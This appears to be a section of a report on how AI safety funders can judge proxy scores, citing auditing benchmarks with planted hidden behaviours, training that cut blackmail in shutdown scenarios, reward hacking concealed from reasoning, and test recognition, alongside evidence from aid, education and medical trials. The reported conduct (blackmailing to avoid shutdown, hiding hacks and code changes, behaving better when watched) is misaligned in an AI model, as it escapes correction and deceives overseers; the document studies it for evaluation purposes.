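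Later work has also weakened the AxBench result against sparse autoencoders. They first scored 0.165 for steering, which Wu and colleagues attributed partly to poor feature labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose and name the features, and sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. In AxBench, LoRA averaged 0.615 for steering and prompting averaged 0.894. Sparse autoencoders therefore had much more room to improve than their first score suggested, but this still doesn't show that they beat prompting, the cheapest alternative.

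### Auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

The DeepMind researcher was more hopeful about tasks such as auditing, in which an investigator looks for hidden problems in a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, built a large test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then went through a weaker or stronger form of training to hide the behaviour.

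An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format. White-box tools, which expose or alter a model's internal activity, helped less, and their effect depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour.

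| How the target learned and hid its behaviour | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Best evidence for other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | 6.7 points better | Varied openings succeeded 86.6% of the time |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points worse | Varied openings succeeded 82.6% of the time |
| Conversations, weaker concealment | About the same | Modest gains |
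| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points worse | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

A funder who tested white-box tools only on the first kind of model would conclude that they work, and one who tested only on the last kind would conclude that they do harm. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind most resembles a future AI system. The last row should worry funders most, because auditors most need to catch systems that are good at hiding their goals.

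To develop the tools quickly, the study's team also used a proxy, checking whether a tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour without running a full investigation. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. Some went unused, such as the simpler version of text completion, which the agent never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Others distracted the agent. A tool meant to make the target more honest led models to report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

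An agent looking for a model's hidden bias against AI regulation found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. A grantee could truthfully report this one example as an eightfold improvement, but that could mislead, because the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, which could change how they rank.

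### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers train a model on cases similar to those they use to measure success. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in three scenarios after different kinds of extra training.

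| Extra training | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30M tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| About 85M tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3M tokens in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two methods tied on this test, but the model trained on giving advice did better on a broader automated audit, although its training looked much less like the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on audits the team had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

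A grantee who cut harmful choices from 22 percent to 1 percent would pass almost any funding gate, and the funder couldn't tell from that score which kind of training the grantee had used. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Their better method isn't proven at scale either. They mostly used small and mid-sized Claude models, and say they have no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on documents they saw earlier in training. So a dataset that works on one company's model may not work on another's. In a later study of simulated deployments, Anthropic found models altering records, hiding code changes and mislabelling transcripts, none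 of which a low score on the original blackmail test would have ruled out.

### Training that hid the shortcuts

In Anthropic's case, the score was accurate for the scenarios it covered, but in an example from Google, the proxy improved while the problem got worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to reward hacking (shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly) became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

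If the total number of hacks rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Fewer mentions of hacking stopped being a sign of safety once training put pressure on what the model wrote. A funder might reasonably have trusted that sign, since a model that plans a shortcut often writes about it. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

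### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 20 percent of real cases but only 2 percent of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the test cases, the measured rate is 11 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate drops to 3.8 percent. A funder would see a reduction of almost two thirds, though the model is no safer. If larger models are better at recognising tests, the same safety method will look more effective at each new size.

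AuditBench includes models with a planted version of this problem. They give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment. Google's report covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so at least one developer treats the problem as part of a standard evaluation.

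A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A funder therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every score is too good. One remedy is to base test cases on records of real work and check whether the model behaves differently when its reasoning mentions a test.

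### Benchmarks that improve by themselves

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on many safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. If the correlation is 0.9, general ability accounts for about 81 percent of the variation in scores between models. A grantee whose method scores 60 on last year's model and 70 on this year's may have contributed nothing to the increase.

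AxBench and AuditBench mostly avoid this problem because they compare different methods on the same models. Funders can likewise ask each grantee to report results with and without the method on the same model. They should also rerun the baseline whenever a new model appears, because a better model can improve the baseline too, as happened with prompting in AxBench.

A benchmark that improves with general ability can still be useful. If larger models solve a safety problem on their own, the funder can spend its money elsewhere, as ARIA did when it cancelled its machine learning award. A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores wouldn't correlate with ability.

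### What makes a proxy easier to trust

The best protection against a narrow score is a second test with different weaknesses. In the opening example, B works on small models with probability 0.9 if its idea is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. Suppose an outside auditor also tests B on unfamiliar cases, which it passes with probability 0.8 if the idea is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. If the two results are independent once we know whether the idea is right, and the funder scales up B only when it passes both tests, the trial's value rises from 1.25 units to 2.40. A second set of cases written like the first would add much less, because a method that exploits the style of one set would exploit the other too.

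The auditor's cases have to stay hidden until the funder has made its decision, because an audit becomes another version of the original test once a team has optimised its method against it. The funder can then publish the cases and pay for new ones next time.

A clean audit also counts for less when the auditor misses many problems. In AuditBench, the agent with the best tool found hidden behaviours 58 percent of the time. If an auditor with that success rate never raised a false alarm, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, in favour of there being nothing to find. On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22 percent, which under the same assumption gives a ratio of only about 1.3. A funder could measure how often an auditor misses problems by slipping a few models with planted problems into the set it checks.

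Testing at several model sizes helps predict whether a safety measure will work at scale. Suppose a monitor beats its baseline by 12 points on a model with 2 billion parameters, 8 points at 8 billion and 4 points at 32 billion. Its lead averages 8 points but shrinks by 4 each time model size quadruples, and would disappear at 128 billion if the trend continued. A monitor with a steady lead of 6 points would be the better choice, despite its lower average. Hobbhahn's scaling condition requires a similar curve, with spending in place of model size. Results at three sizes can reveal that an advantage is already shrinking, though not whether the trend will continue.

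### Whether a gamed measure is a reason to stop

Supporters of strict gates could argue that this strengthens their case. If a project's main score rises but a separate audit shows no improvement, the funder has learned that the method doesn't do what the team hoped, and can stop paying for it. This is a good argument when the funder has a second measure, because with only the main score, the funder would have given the project more money.

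The gap is also weaker evidence against the underlying idea than it looks, because optimising a measure tends to inflate the scores of good projects too. Suppose 80 percent of projects with wrong ideas show such a gap, and so do 60 percent of those with right ones. Finding a gap then lowers the probability that an idea is right from 0.30 only to about 0.24. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on similar dilemmas didn't carry over to separate audits, but the same project produced the advice data, which did better. A funder that closed the project when the first method failed the audit could have lost the advice data.

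A funder could reasonably refuse the scale-up grant for the method that failed the audit, but let the team try once more with a fixed budget and a new hidden test. The case for stopping altogether is stronger if the second attempt shows the same gap, or if the team knew about the problem and left it out of its report.

### Checking early scores against later results

Researchers could settle much of this by taking methods tested on older or smaller models, running them on newer ones, and checking whether the early scores predicted the later results. An inexpensive first step would be to check whether the same tools do best on both the Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B versions of the models that AuditBench released. Following methods over several years would be more informative, and funders could make this possible by requiring grantees to keep their code in a form that others can run.

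The study would have to include methods that scored badly at first, or it couldn't show how many good ones the early test rejected. It would also need enough methods to estimate the correlation between early and later scores with useful precision. If the correlation is 0.5 in a sample of 20 methods, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 60 methods, it narrows to about 0.28 to 0.67.

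If results in small trials and on larger models are related roughly linearly, a funder could estimate a method's expected lead over the average on the larger model by multiplying its lead in the small trial by the correlation between the two sets of results, with both leads measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, a method that leads by 2 in a small trial should lead by about 1 on the larger model. With a correlation of 0.1, it should lead by only 0.2, and the funder would do better to fund the search for a better measure before running more trials.

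## How well staged selection has worked in other fields

AI safety has no long record of early scores and later results, but some other fields do. Aid agencies, energy officials, education departments and medical researchers have paid for small tests and expanded what did well. Some have published the later results.

### Development Innovation Ventures

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a small programme co-founded by the economist Michael Kremer, in 2010. Anyone could apply, in any area of development. DIV offered small grants to pilot ideas, larger ones to test them rigorously, and the largest to expand ideas with good evidence behind them. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, gives results for the first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations. The last column of the table divides the number of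 people reached by the money awarded.

| Stage | Upper limit | Awards | Total awarded | Share reaching over a million people | People reached per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $100,000 | 24 | $2.4M | 17% | 8.3 |
| Test | $1M | 18 | $9.6M | 25% | 8.1 |
| Transition to scale | $15M | 1 | $7.4M | 100% | 0.3 |

The differences in the share reaching a million people are not statistically significant. Pilots did about as well per dollar as the larger tests, although aid workers have a saying that pilots never scale.

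Nine of the 41 innovations, or 22 percent, reached more than a million people. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 37 percent. Those nine accounted for over 95 percent of the 56 million people who had directly used any of the innovations by the end of 2018, according to Kremer (2019).

Kremer and three colleagues used this concentration to estimate DIV's return without measuring every project. They added up the benefits of a few large successes, counted everything else as zero, and compared the sum with the cost of the whole portfolio. By 2019, five innovations had produced about $281 million in benefits. The portfolio had cost $16 million, including administration, so the return was at least 17 to 1. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same method to that fund's investments.

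One of DIV's five successes was a project to sell affordable reading glasses. DIV paid $430,000, about 5 percent of the total investment in the idea. In a trial, glasses had raised tea pickers' productivity by 22 percent. Kremer and colleagues assumed half that gain for the 6.8 million pairs distributed and credited DIV with 5 percent of the benefit, or $31.8 million.

These assumptions are cautious about the size of the benefit, but they don't show how much of it DIV caused. Some of the glasses might have reached people without DIV's money, and Kremer acknowledges that the method can't show how many. He also helped develop some of the innovations in the portfolio.

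The record has a bigger gap for a funder considering gates, because only two of the 41 innovations received a second award in this period (software for community health workers and report cards for Indian voters). The 17-to-1 return is good evidence for making many small, varied awards, but not for DIV's ability to pick which innovations to expand. ARPA-E's record has a similar weakness, since its managers seldom ended a project.

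Kremer and colleagues also looked at what the nine large successes had in common. Innovations that cost less than $3 per person were three times as likely to reach a million people as more expensive ones. Those that used an existing distribution network, such as a government or a large company, were also three times as likely to reach that scale. Projects that already had experimental evidence of their impact and cost-effectiveness when they applied were five times as likely. In *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, Kremer and Thomas found a similar pattern in awards up to 2014. The sample is small, though, and innovators may pay for an experiment only when they already expect a good result.

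DIV had trouble getting its own agency to use what it learned. Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* gives a few good examples of cooperation with USAID's country offices, but says DIV's reach among them was limited. DIV closed in 2025, when the Trump administration dismantled USAID. By then it had made 327 investments in 53 countries, according to the Center for Global Development.

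Its former leaders relaunched it in February 2026 as a nonprofit, the DIV Fund. Fortune (2026) reports that they had raised $48 million from Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor, and had set aside $20 million of it for earlier grantees. The fund hopes to give $25 million a year, a little over half its old budget. It will need more donors to do that, because it is spreading the other $28 million over four years, according to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026). The fund now limits each grant to $1.5 million, according to DIV Fund's *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*. That is a tenth of the old limit, so other organisations will have to pay for most of any expansion.

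### Energy start-ups and proof of concept

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme gives companies a small first grant and lets the winners apply for a larger second one. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cutoff. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used these rankings to compare companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike except for the grant, so this comparison is far better evidence of cause and effect than DIV's record.

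In an earlier draft, Howell reports that a first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. At that rate, the department paid about $1.7 million for each additional company that attracted venture capital. More than two thirds of the increase came within two years. The grants also increased patenting and revenue.

The second grant, worth about $1 million, had almost no measurable effect. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports only a small rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and Howell found signs that the stronger companies were the ones that didn't apply. A company that has just raised private money has little reason to apply for another government grant.

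Some large second grants may still be worthwhile, because Howell could measure their effect only on companies that still wanted the money. In AI safety, few private investors would take over funding a good project, so the best teams are more likely to come back to the same funder.

In Howell's study, the first grant seems to have helped companies because they used the money to build prototypes, which let investors see whether the technology worked. The evidence fitted less well with the idea that investors treated the grant as a seal of approval. A safety funder could try the same thing by paying a team to build a working version of its method that AI companies and other funders can test for themselves.

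Venture capital funding, however, measures expected profit, and a tool that prevents a catastrophe may never be profitable. Schonander (2026) argues that even the small-business programme, whose first grants are now around $200,000, needs better feasibility testing and more experimental grantmaking.

### Tiered grants in American schools

The US Department of Education's Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) gives a better idea of how much early evidence is worth. It awarded $1.4 billion in 172 grants from 2010 to 2016. Development grants funded new ideas that didn't yet have evidence of better student results, while Validation and Scale-up grants expanded strategies that did. Every grantee had to pay for an independent evaluation. *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 148 evaluations that finished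 in time.

| Type of grant | Grants awarded | Evaluations reviewed | Evaluations with a positive effect on students and no negative ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 115 | 99 | 15% |
| Validation | 46 | 40 | 48% |
| Scale-up | 11 | 9 | 56% |

Validation grantees succeeded about three times as often as Development grantees. Part of the gap comes from weaker evaluations. About a third of the Development evaluations fell short of the department's standards, so those grants couldn't count as successes. Excluding them raises the Development success rate to about 23 percent.

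By Bayes' rule, a rise from 23 to 48 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 3, not far below the 4 of the better trial in the A-and-B example. The true ratio may be lower, because larger trials are better at detecting an effect. Prior evidence still seems to have been useful, though far from conclusive, since about half of the strategies that had done well before didn't clearly do so again.

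Few projects went through the whole sequence. Of the Development and Validation grantees with good results, 38 percent (about 13 of 34) won a grant in the next tier. The two upper tiers accounted for 57 grants and almost three quarters of the money, so most of it must have gone to strategies whose evidence came from outside i3.

The results at full scale are also uncertain, because about two thirds of Scale-up grantees left out of the evaluation a fairly large number of the schools, teachers or students they served, often without explaining why.

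The department was more successful at improving the evaluations. It spent $25 million, less than 2 percent of the fund, on expert help for the evaluators. Of 21 Development grantees that had proposed a weak design, 14 came up with one that could meet the department's standards. In the end, 76 percent of i3 evaluations met them, compared with 42 percent of all other studies the department had reviewed. But Goodson and colleagues couldn't find any features that successful strategies shared, because nearly every grantee had combined several activities in its own way.

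### When a large trial still can't settle the question

A rigorous trial can still be too imprecise to be useful. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 randomised trials backed by one British and one American funder, with 1.2 million students in total. Both funders publish every result, so the record includes disappointing trials. The average programme raised students' results by only 0.06 standard deviations, while the average 95 percent confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide.

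Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, a likelihood ratio that averages over the plausible effects of a programme that works. They classed the 40 percent of trials with a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 as uninformative. The evidence favoured no effect in 38 percent of trials and a real effect in 23 percent.

"Uninformative" is a little too strong from a funder's point of view. In the A-and-B example, a likelihood ratio of 1.24 was enough to change the choice, so a result with a ratio of 2 could be well worth having. Whether it is worth £500,000, roughly what the British funder spends on a trial, depends on how much money the decision involves.

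The trials were planned for much bigger effects than they found. On average, a trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.21 or more, over three times the average effect. Only nine of the 141 had the customary 80 percent chance of detecting 0.06. To detect 0.04, researchers would need nearly 20,000 students even with the simplest design. The winner's disappointment is severe here, because in a trial of average precision an estimate has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

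### A cancer trial that dropped treatments early

STAMPEDE, a British-led trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer, is a much better model for a funder with several candidates. It opened in 2005 with one group on standard hormone treatment and five groups that added one or two other drugs. The researchers wanted to know which treatments lengthened life, but that takes many years to measure, so at three planned reviews they looked at how long patients lived without the disease getting worse. Men with this cancer usually die of it only after it has begun to progress again, so a drug that doesn't delay progression probably won't lengthen life.

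The first review was lenient. A useless drug had a 50 percent chance of passing, and a drug as good as the researchers hoped had a 95 percent chance, the same rates as in the easier version of Hobbhahn's ladder. At the second and third reviews, the researchers had more data, so they could cut a useless drug's chance of passing to 25 and then 10 percent without making it harder for a good drug to pass.

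In 2011, after the second review, the researchers stopped recruiting for the two groups taking celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug. Adding it to standard treatment had reduced the rate of progression or death by about 6 percent, short of the 8 percent needed to continue. The other three groups continued to the final comparison of survival. Docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, lowered the death rate by 22 percent, while zoledronic acid, a bone drug, made no clear difference.

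The researchers used disease progression only to drop drugs, and declared a drug a success only if it improved survival. AI safety funders often take a greater risk by making a large grant because a proxy measure looks good, without later testing the outcome they care about.

Sharing one control group also meant the trial needed far fewer patients, and the researchers could add new drugs as they became available. They added abiraterone, a newer hormone drug, in 2011, and it lowered the death rate by 37 percent. A shared baseline also saves money in the contest between eight monitors, which takes 2,745 runs. Eight separate comparisons, each with its own baseline, would take 4,880.

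### Why effects shrink

In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the University of Chicago economist John List gives several reasons why programmes that do well in a pilot often disappoint when they grow. The pilot's result may have been a false positive, or its participants may have been unusually keen or likely to benefit. The pilot may also have relied on a setting or on talented staff that a larger programme can't reproduce. Growth can raise the cost of each unit and magnify side effects that were too small to notice at first.

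Imprecise trials make the first problem worse. Suppose 10 of 100 education programmes have a true effect of 0.06 and the rest do nothing. If each trial has a 23 percent chance of detecting that effect, the average in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's sample, about 2.3 of the ten good programmes will have a significant positive result. So will about 2.3 of the other 90, because 2.5 percent of them will pass by chance. If a funder then expanded every programme that passed, about half of them would have no effect.

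The British trials also give some evidence about settings and staff. The average effect was 0.05 when researchers tested programmes under ideal conditions, and 0.01 under more ordinary conditions with less supervision from the developers. The comparison is rough because it is mostly between different programmes, and only 23 of the 140 results came from ordinary conditions.

Rising costs could be a serious problem for safety work that depends on rare skills. Suppose four of the best auditors in the field find 20 serious faults in AI systems during a $1 million pilot, at $50,000 per fault. The funder then spends $20 million, hoping to find 400. But the new auditors find half as many faults each, and competition for staff raises the cost of employing each auditor by 50 percent. The funder can therefore employ only about 53 auditors, who find about 133 faults at $150,000 each. The larger programme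 is a third as cost-effective as the pilot, even though the pilot result was correct.

A guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA, 2026) defines scaling as reaching a large and growing share of the people in need without losing impact. It warns that this takes more than repeating a successful pilot. A safety funder could build some of the difficulty of scaling into the trial, for example by having ordinary engineers run a monitor instead of its inventors.

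### What carries over to AI safety

Technical safety tools share some of the features that were associated with success in DIV's portfolio. Software costs little to copy, and a handful of AI companies could deploy a good monitor very widely, much as governments did with some of DIV's innovations. These features apply less to training programmes and audit teams, which have to hire more people as they grow.

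Safety researchers should also be able to get precise results more easily. They can run a monitor on hundreds of cases in a few days, while STAMPEDE took more than five years to drop celecoxib and almost ten to show that docetaxel lengthens life. Some effects in safety research are also large, such as the fall in Claude's harmful choices from 22 to 1 percent. A safety funder who plans the trial well can avoid most of the imprecision that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found in education.

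AI safety lacks a known link between the early measure and the final outcome. Doctors had followed many men with prostate cancer until they died, so they knew how progression related to survival. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes with and without a given safety method. The closest substitute is to check whether early scores predict results on later models, but those results still don't measure the harm itself.

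Without that link, a funder can still use some tests to drop candidates. Suppose a test today passes 95 percent of the methods that will work on future systems and 75 percent of those that won't. If a method starts with a 0.30 probability of working, passing raises that only to 0.35, but failing lowers it to 0.08. The funder then has good reason to drop the methods that fail, but little more reason than before to give $20 million to one that passes.

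This works for a monitor, because one that misses clumsy sabotage today is unlikely to catch skilled sabotage later. It is riskier for interpretability tools, since some of their supporters expect them to become useful only when simpler methods stop working. Suppose a tool has a 0.30 probability of working later, and that 60 percent of the tools that will work pass today's test, compared with 50 percent of the others. Failing the test then lowers that probability only to 0.26, so a funder who dropped the tools that failed would be choosing almost at random.

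A funder can't learn from an accuracy test whether anyone will adopt a method that passes. Kathryn Oliver, who studies how evidence informs policy, similarly said in the Associated Press report carried by Fortune that randomised trials are the best way to find out whether something works, but not whether people find it acceptable. An AI company might reject an accurate monitor for slowing down its products. Before the trial, the funder could ask one or two companies what result would persuade them to use the method, and set the pass mark accordingly.

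Someone also has to pay for the expansion. DIV could rely on governments and customers for much of the money, and the energy start-ups could turn to investors, but safety projects have fewer sources of funding. In i3, grantees with good results had to apply again for a larger grant, and most never received one. A safety funder could reserve the money for a scale-up grant before the first trial begins.

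## How grantees and funders behave when money can be stopped

Most of the calculations so far assume that researchers do the same work whatever the terms of their grant, and that the funder stops paying when a project fails its gate. In practice, a researcher who could lose a grant may choose work that is less likely to fail or hide bad news, and a funder who likes a team may find a reason to keep paying it.

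### Why an early gate favours safe work

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 40 percent of the time. The new one succeeds 80 percent of the time if the idea behind it is right and 20 percent if it is wrong. The idea has a 30 percent chance of being right, so the new method succeeds only 38 percent of the time in the first period. But a worker who tries it first, and goes back to the familiar method if it fails, can expect 0.85 successes over the two periods, compared with 0.80 for one who uses the familiar method in both.

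The funder should therefore want the researcher to try the new method. But if the funder renews the grant only after a first-year success, a researcher who mainly wants to keep the job will choose the safer method, which has a 40 percent chance of succeeding in the first year, compared with 38 percent for the new one. The funder can learn more from the full two-year record than from the first year alone.

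| Result in year one, then year two | Probability if the researcher plays safe | Probability if the researcher tries the new method | Likelihood ratio in favour of having tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 16% | 22% | 1.38 |
| Failure, success | 24% | 25% | 1.03 |
| Failure, failure | 36% | 37% | 1.03 |
| Success, failure | 24% | 16% | 0.67 |

Manso's main result is that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for late success. Part of the reason is that an early success followed by a failure is the best evidence that the researcher played safe. Under such a contract, someone who succeeds and then fails can earn less than someone who fails twice. The reward for late success gives people a reason to work hard in the meantime.

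In the model, the threat of losing the job discourages shirking but also pushes people towards familiar methods, so it can either help or hurt exploration. This complicates the case for staged funding, because the value of a real option comes from being able to stop.

Manso and Florian Ederer tested the theory in a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80 percent of players whose contract tolerated early failure ended up with the best location, compared with 60 percent on a fixed wage and 40 percent on ordinary performance pay. The experiment also found some evidence that the threat of termination discourages innovation, and that a guaranteed payment on dismissal reduces this effect. However, the players had much less to lose than researchers, whose careers are at stake.

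### Patient funding in biology

Better evidence comes from American biology. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute usually appointed scientists for five years at a time (now seven) and let them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for three to five years, and its reviewers often want to see preliminary results first.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners, who still depended largely on NIH grants. They dropped 49 people who had no close match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment.

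| Papers published after appointment | Howard Hughes scientists compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the 5% most cited of their year | 55% more |
| Among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Cited less than any of the scientist's earlier papers | 35% more |

The Howard Hughes scientists had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they took more risks. They also reused about 10 percent fewer of their old research topics, measured by the keywords on their papers.

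The appointments weren't random, though, and the Howard Hughes scientists were already ahead. Before any adjustment, they had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that the selection panels spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. Besides the long horizon, the programme gave its scientists generous budgets and detailed advice, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. So the study is fairly good evidence that the whole package encourages risk-taking, but weaker evidence that removing an early gate alone would.

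The gap in output appeared only after four or five years. If the value of safety work halves every two years, a result that arrives after five years is worth about 18 percent of what it would be worth today. A safety funder with short timelines therefore can't simply copy the institute's long grant terms, though faster research with AI might produce the benefit sooner.

Howard Hughes is also stricter than its reputation suggests. It ended support for 15.5 percent of the scientists at their first review and for 28.3 percent of the rest at their second. At those rates, about 39 percent lose their funding within two terms, whereas ARPA-E had terminated 5 percent of its projects by early 2014. A scientist's achievements had little effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second, which roughly matches the early patience and later firmness that are optimal in Manso's model.

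### Size and length

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed 4,175 American professors. Each imagined receiving a grant with a randomly assigned size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and length, from two to ten years, then picked the two most important changes it would allow.

By the study's estimates, going from the smallest grant to the largest raises the share of professors who would expand existing work by about 8 percentage points and lowers the share who would try something new by about 5. The second result could easily be due to chance, since its p-value is 0.12 after adjusting for the number of comparisons. If it holds, it suits staged funding quite well, because the funder would use small grants to explore and large ones to expand.

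Longer grants made professors care less about speed, but only tenured professors became more willing to take risks. Doubling a grant's length increased risk-taking by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Most people in AI safety nonprofits have nothing like tenure, so an extra year of funding may not make them much more willing to take risks unless it also changes their job prospects.

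All these effects are small, and they describe what people said they would do with hypothetical money. Only 3.3 percent of the professors contacted completed the survey, although Myers and Tham found few large differences between respondents and nonrespondents. The average professor would give up only about $57,000, or 7 percent of a typical grant in the survey, for another year to spend the money. A safety researcher whose whole salary comes from the grant might give up much more.

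### The complaint about ambition

Some safety researchers think the field already rewards caution. Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in 2026 that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research, and he praised people who had taken on hard problems without success. His examples of ambitious work included deep learning theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and decisions are.

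One reply agreed about jobs, since AI companies push people towards the companies' current problems, but not about funding. It also argued that ambition had made some interpretability research worse, because people overstated their progress towards grand goals. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving listed about $40 million in grants from the past year for mathematical work aimed at strong assurances of safety, and said the organisation wanted to fund more. Coefficient Giving says in an account of its plans that it encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

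The $40 million shows that ambitious researchers can get money, but not how many failed to or how many proposed something safer because they expected a refusal. Braun later explained that he hadn't meant such funding was extremely hard to get, or that grantmakers could easily fix the problem. He wrote that ambitious proposals are hard to judge because they rarely have good short-term milestones. A gate after one year would make this worse for these projects, unless the test is something a long project can pass early, such as proving a simple case.

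### When the researcher knows more than the funder

Leniency also has a drawback, because the researcher usually learns the bad news first. Bergemann and Hege (2001) note in *The Financing of Innovation* that researchers may keep negative signals to themselves because they are overconfident or want to prolong the search. In their model, the researcher can also spend the money on something else. A researcher who does this learns nothing about the project, so it looks as promising as before and they can ask for another year.

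Suppose a project costs $1 million a year, success is worth $20 million, and the idea has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each year's work has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. Every year without success lowers the probability that the idea is right, from 50 percent to 41, 33, 26, 19 and then 14. Another year is worth paying for if

probability × 0.3 × $20 million > $1 million

which requires a probability above 1 in 6. The funder should therefore pay for up to five years. But if the team can use the money for its own ends, its share of a success must be worth at least as much to it as the $1 million it could divert. The expected benefit then has to cover the cost twice, which raises the threshold to 1 in 3. By the third year the probability is just below that, so the funding ends after two years at most, and a project that deserved five loses three of them.

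Bergemann and Hege also find, surprisingly, that close supervision can make the overall outcome worse in their model. A funder who can see that the team did no real work knows that the project is still promising, and so is willing to pay again. The team can count on this, which makes delay attractive. If the funder can't see what the team did, it assumes that the team tried and failed, becomes more pessimistic, and eventually stops. This works better overall because it commits the funder to an end date. The result is an objection to relying on a programme manager who talks to the team every month, because the manager knows more but may find it harder to refuse another extension.

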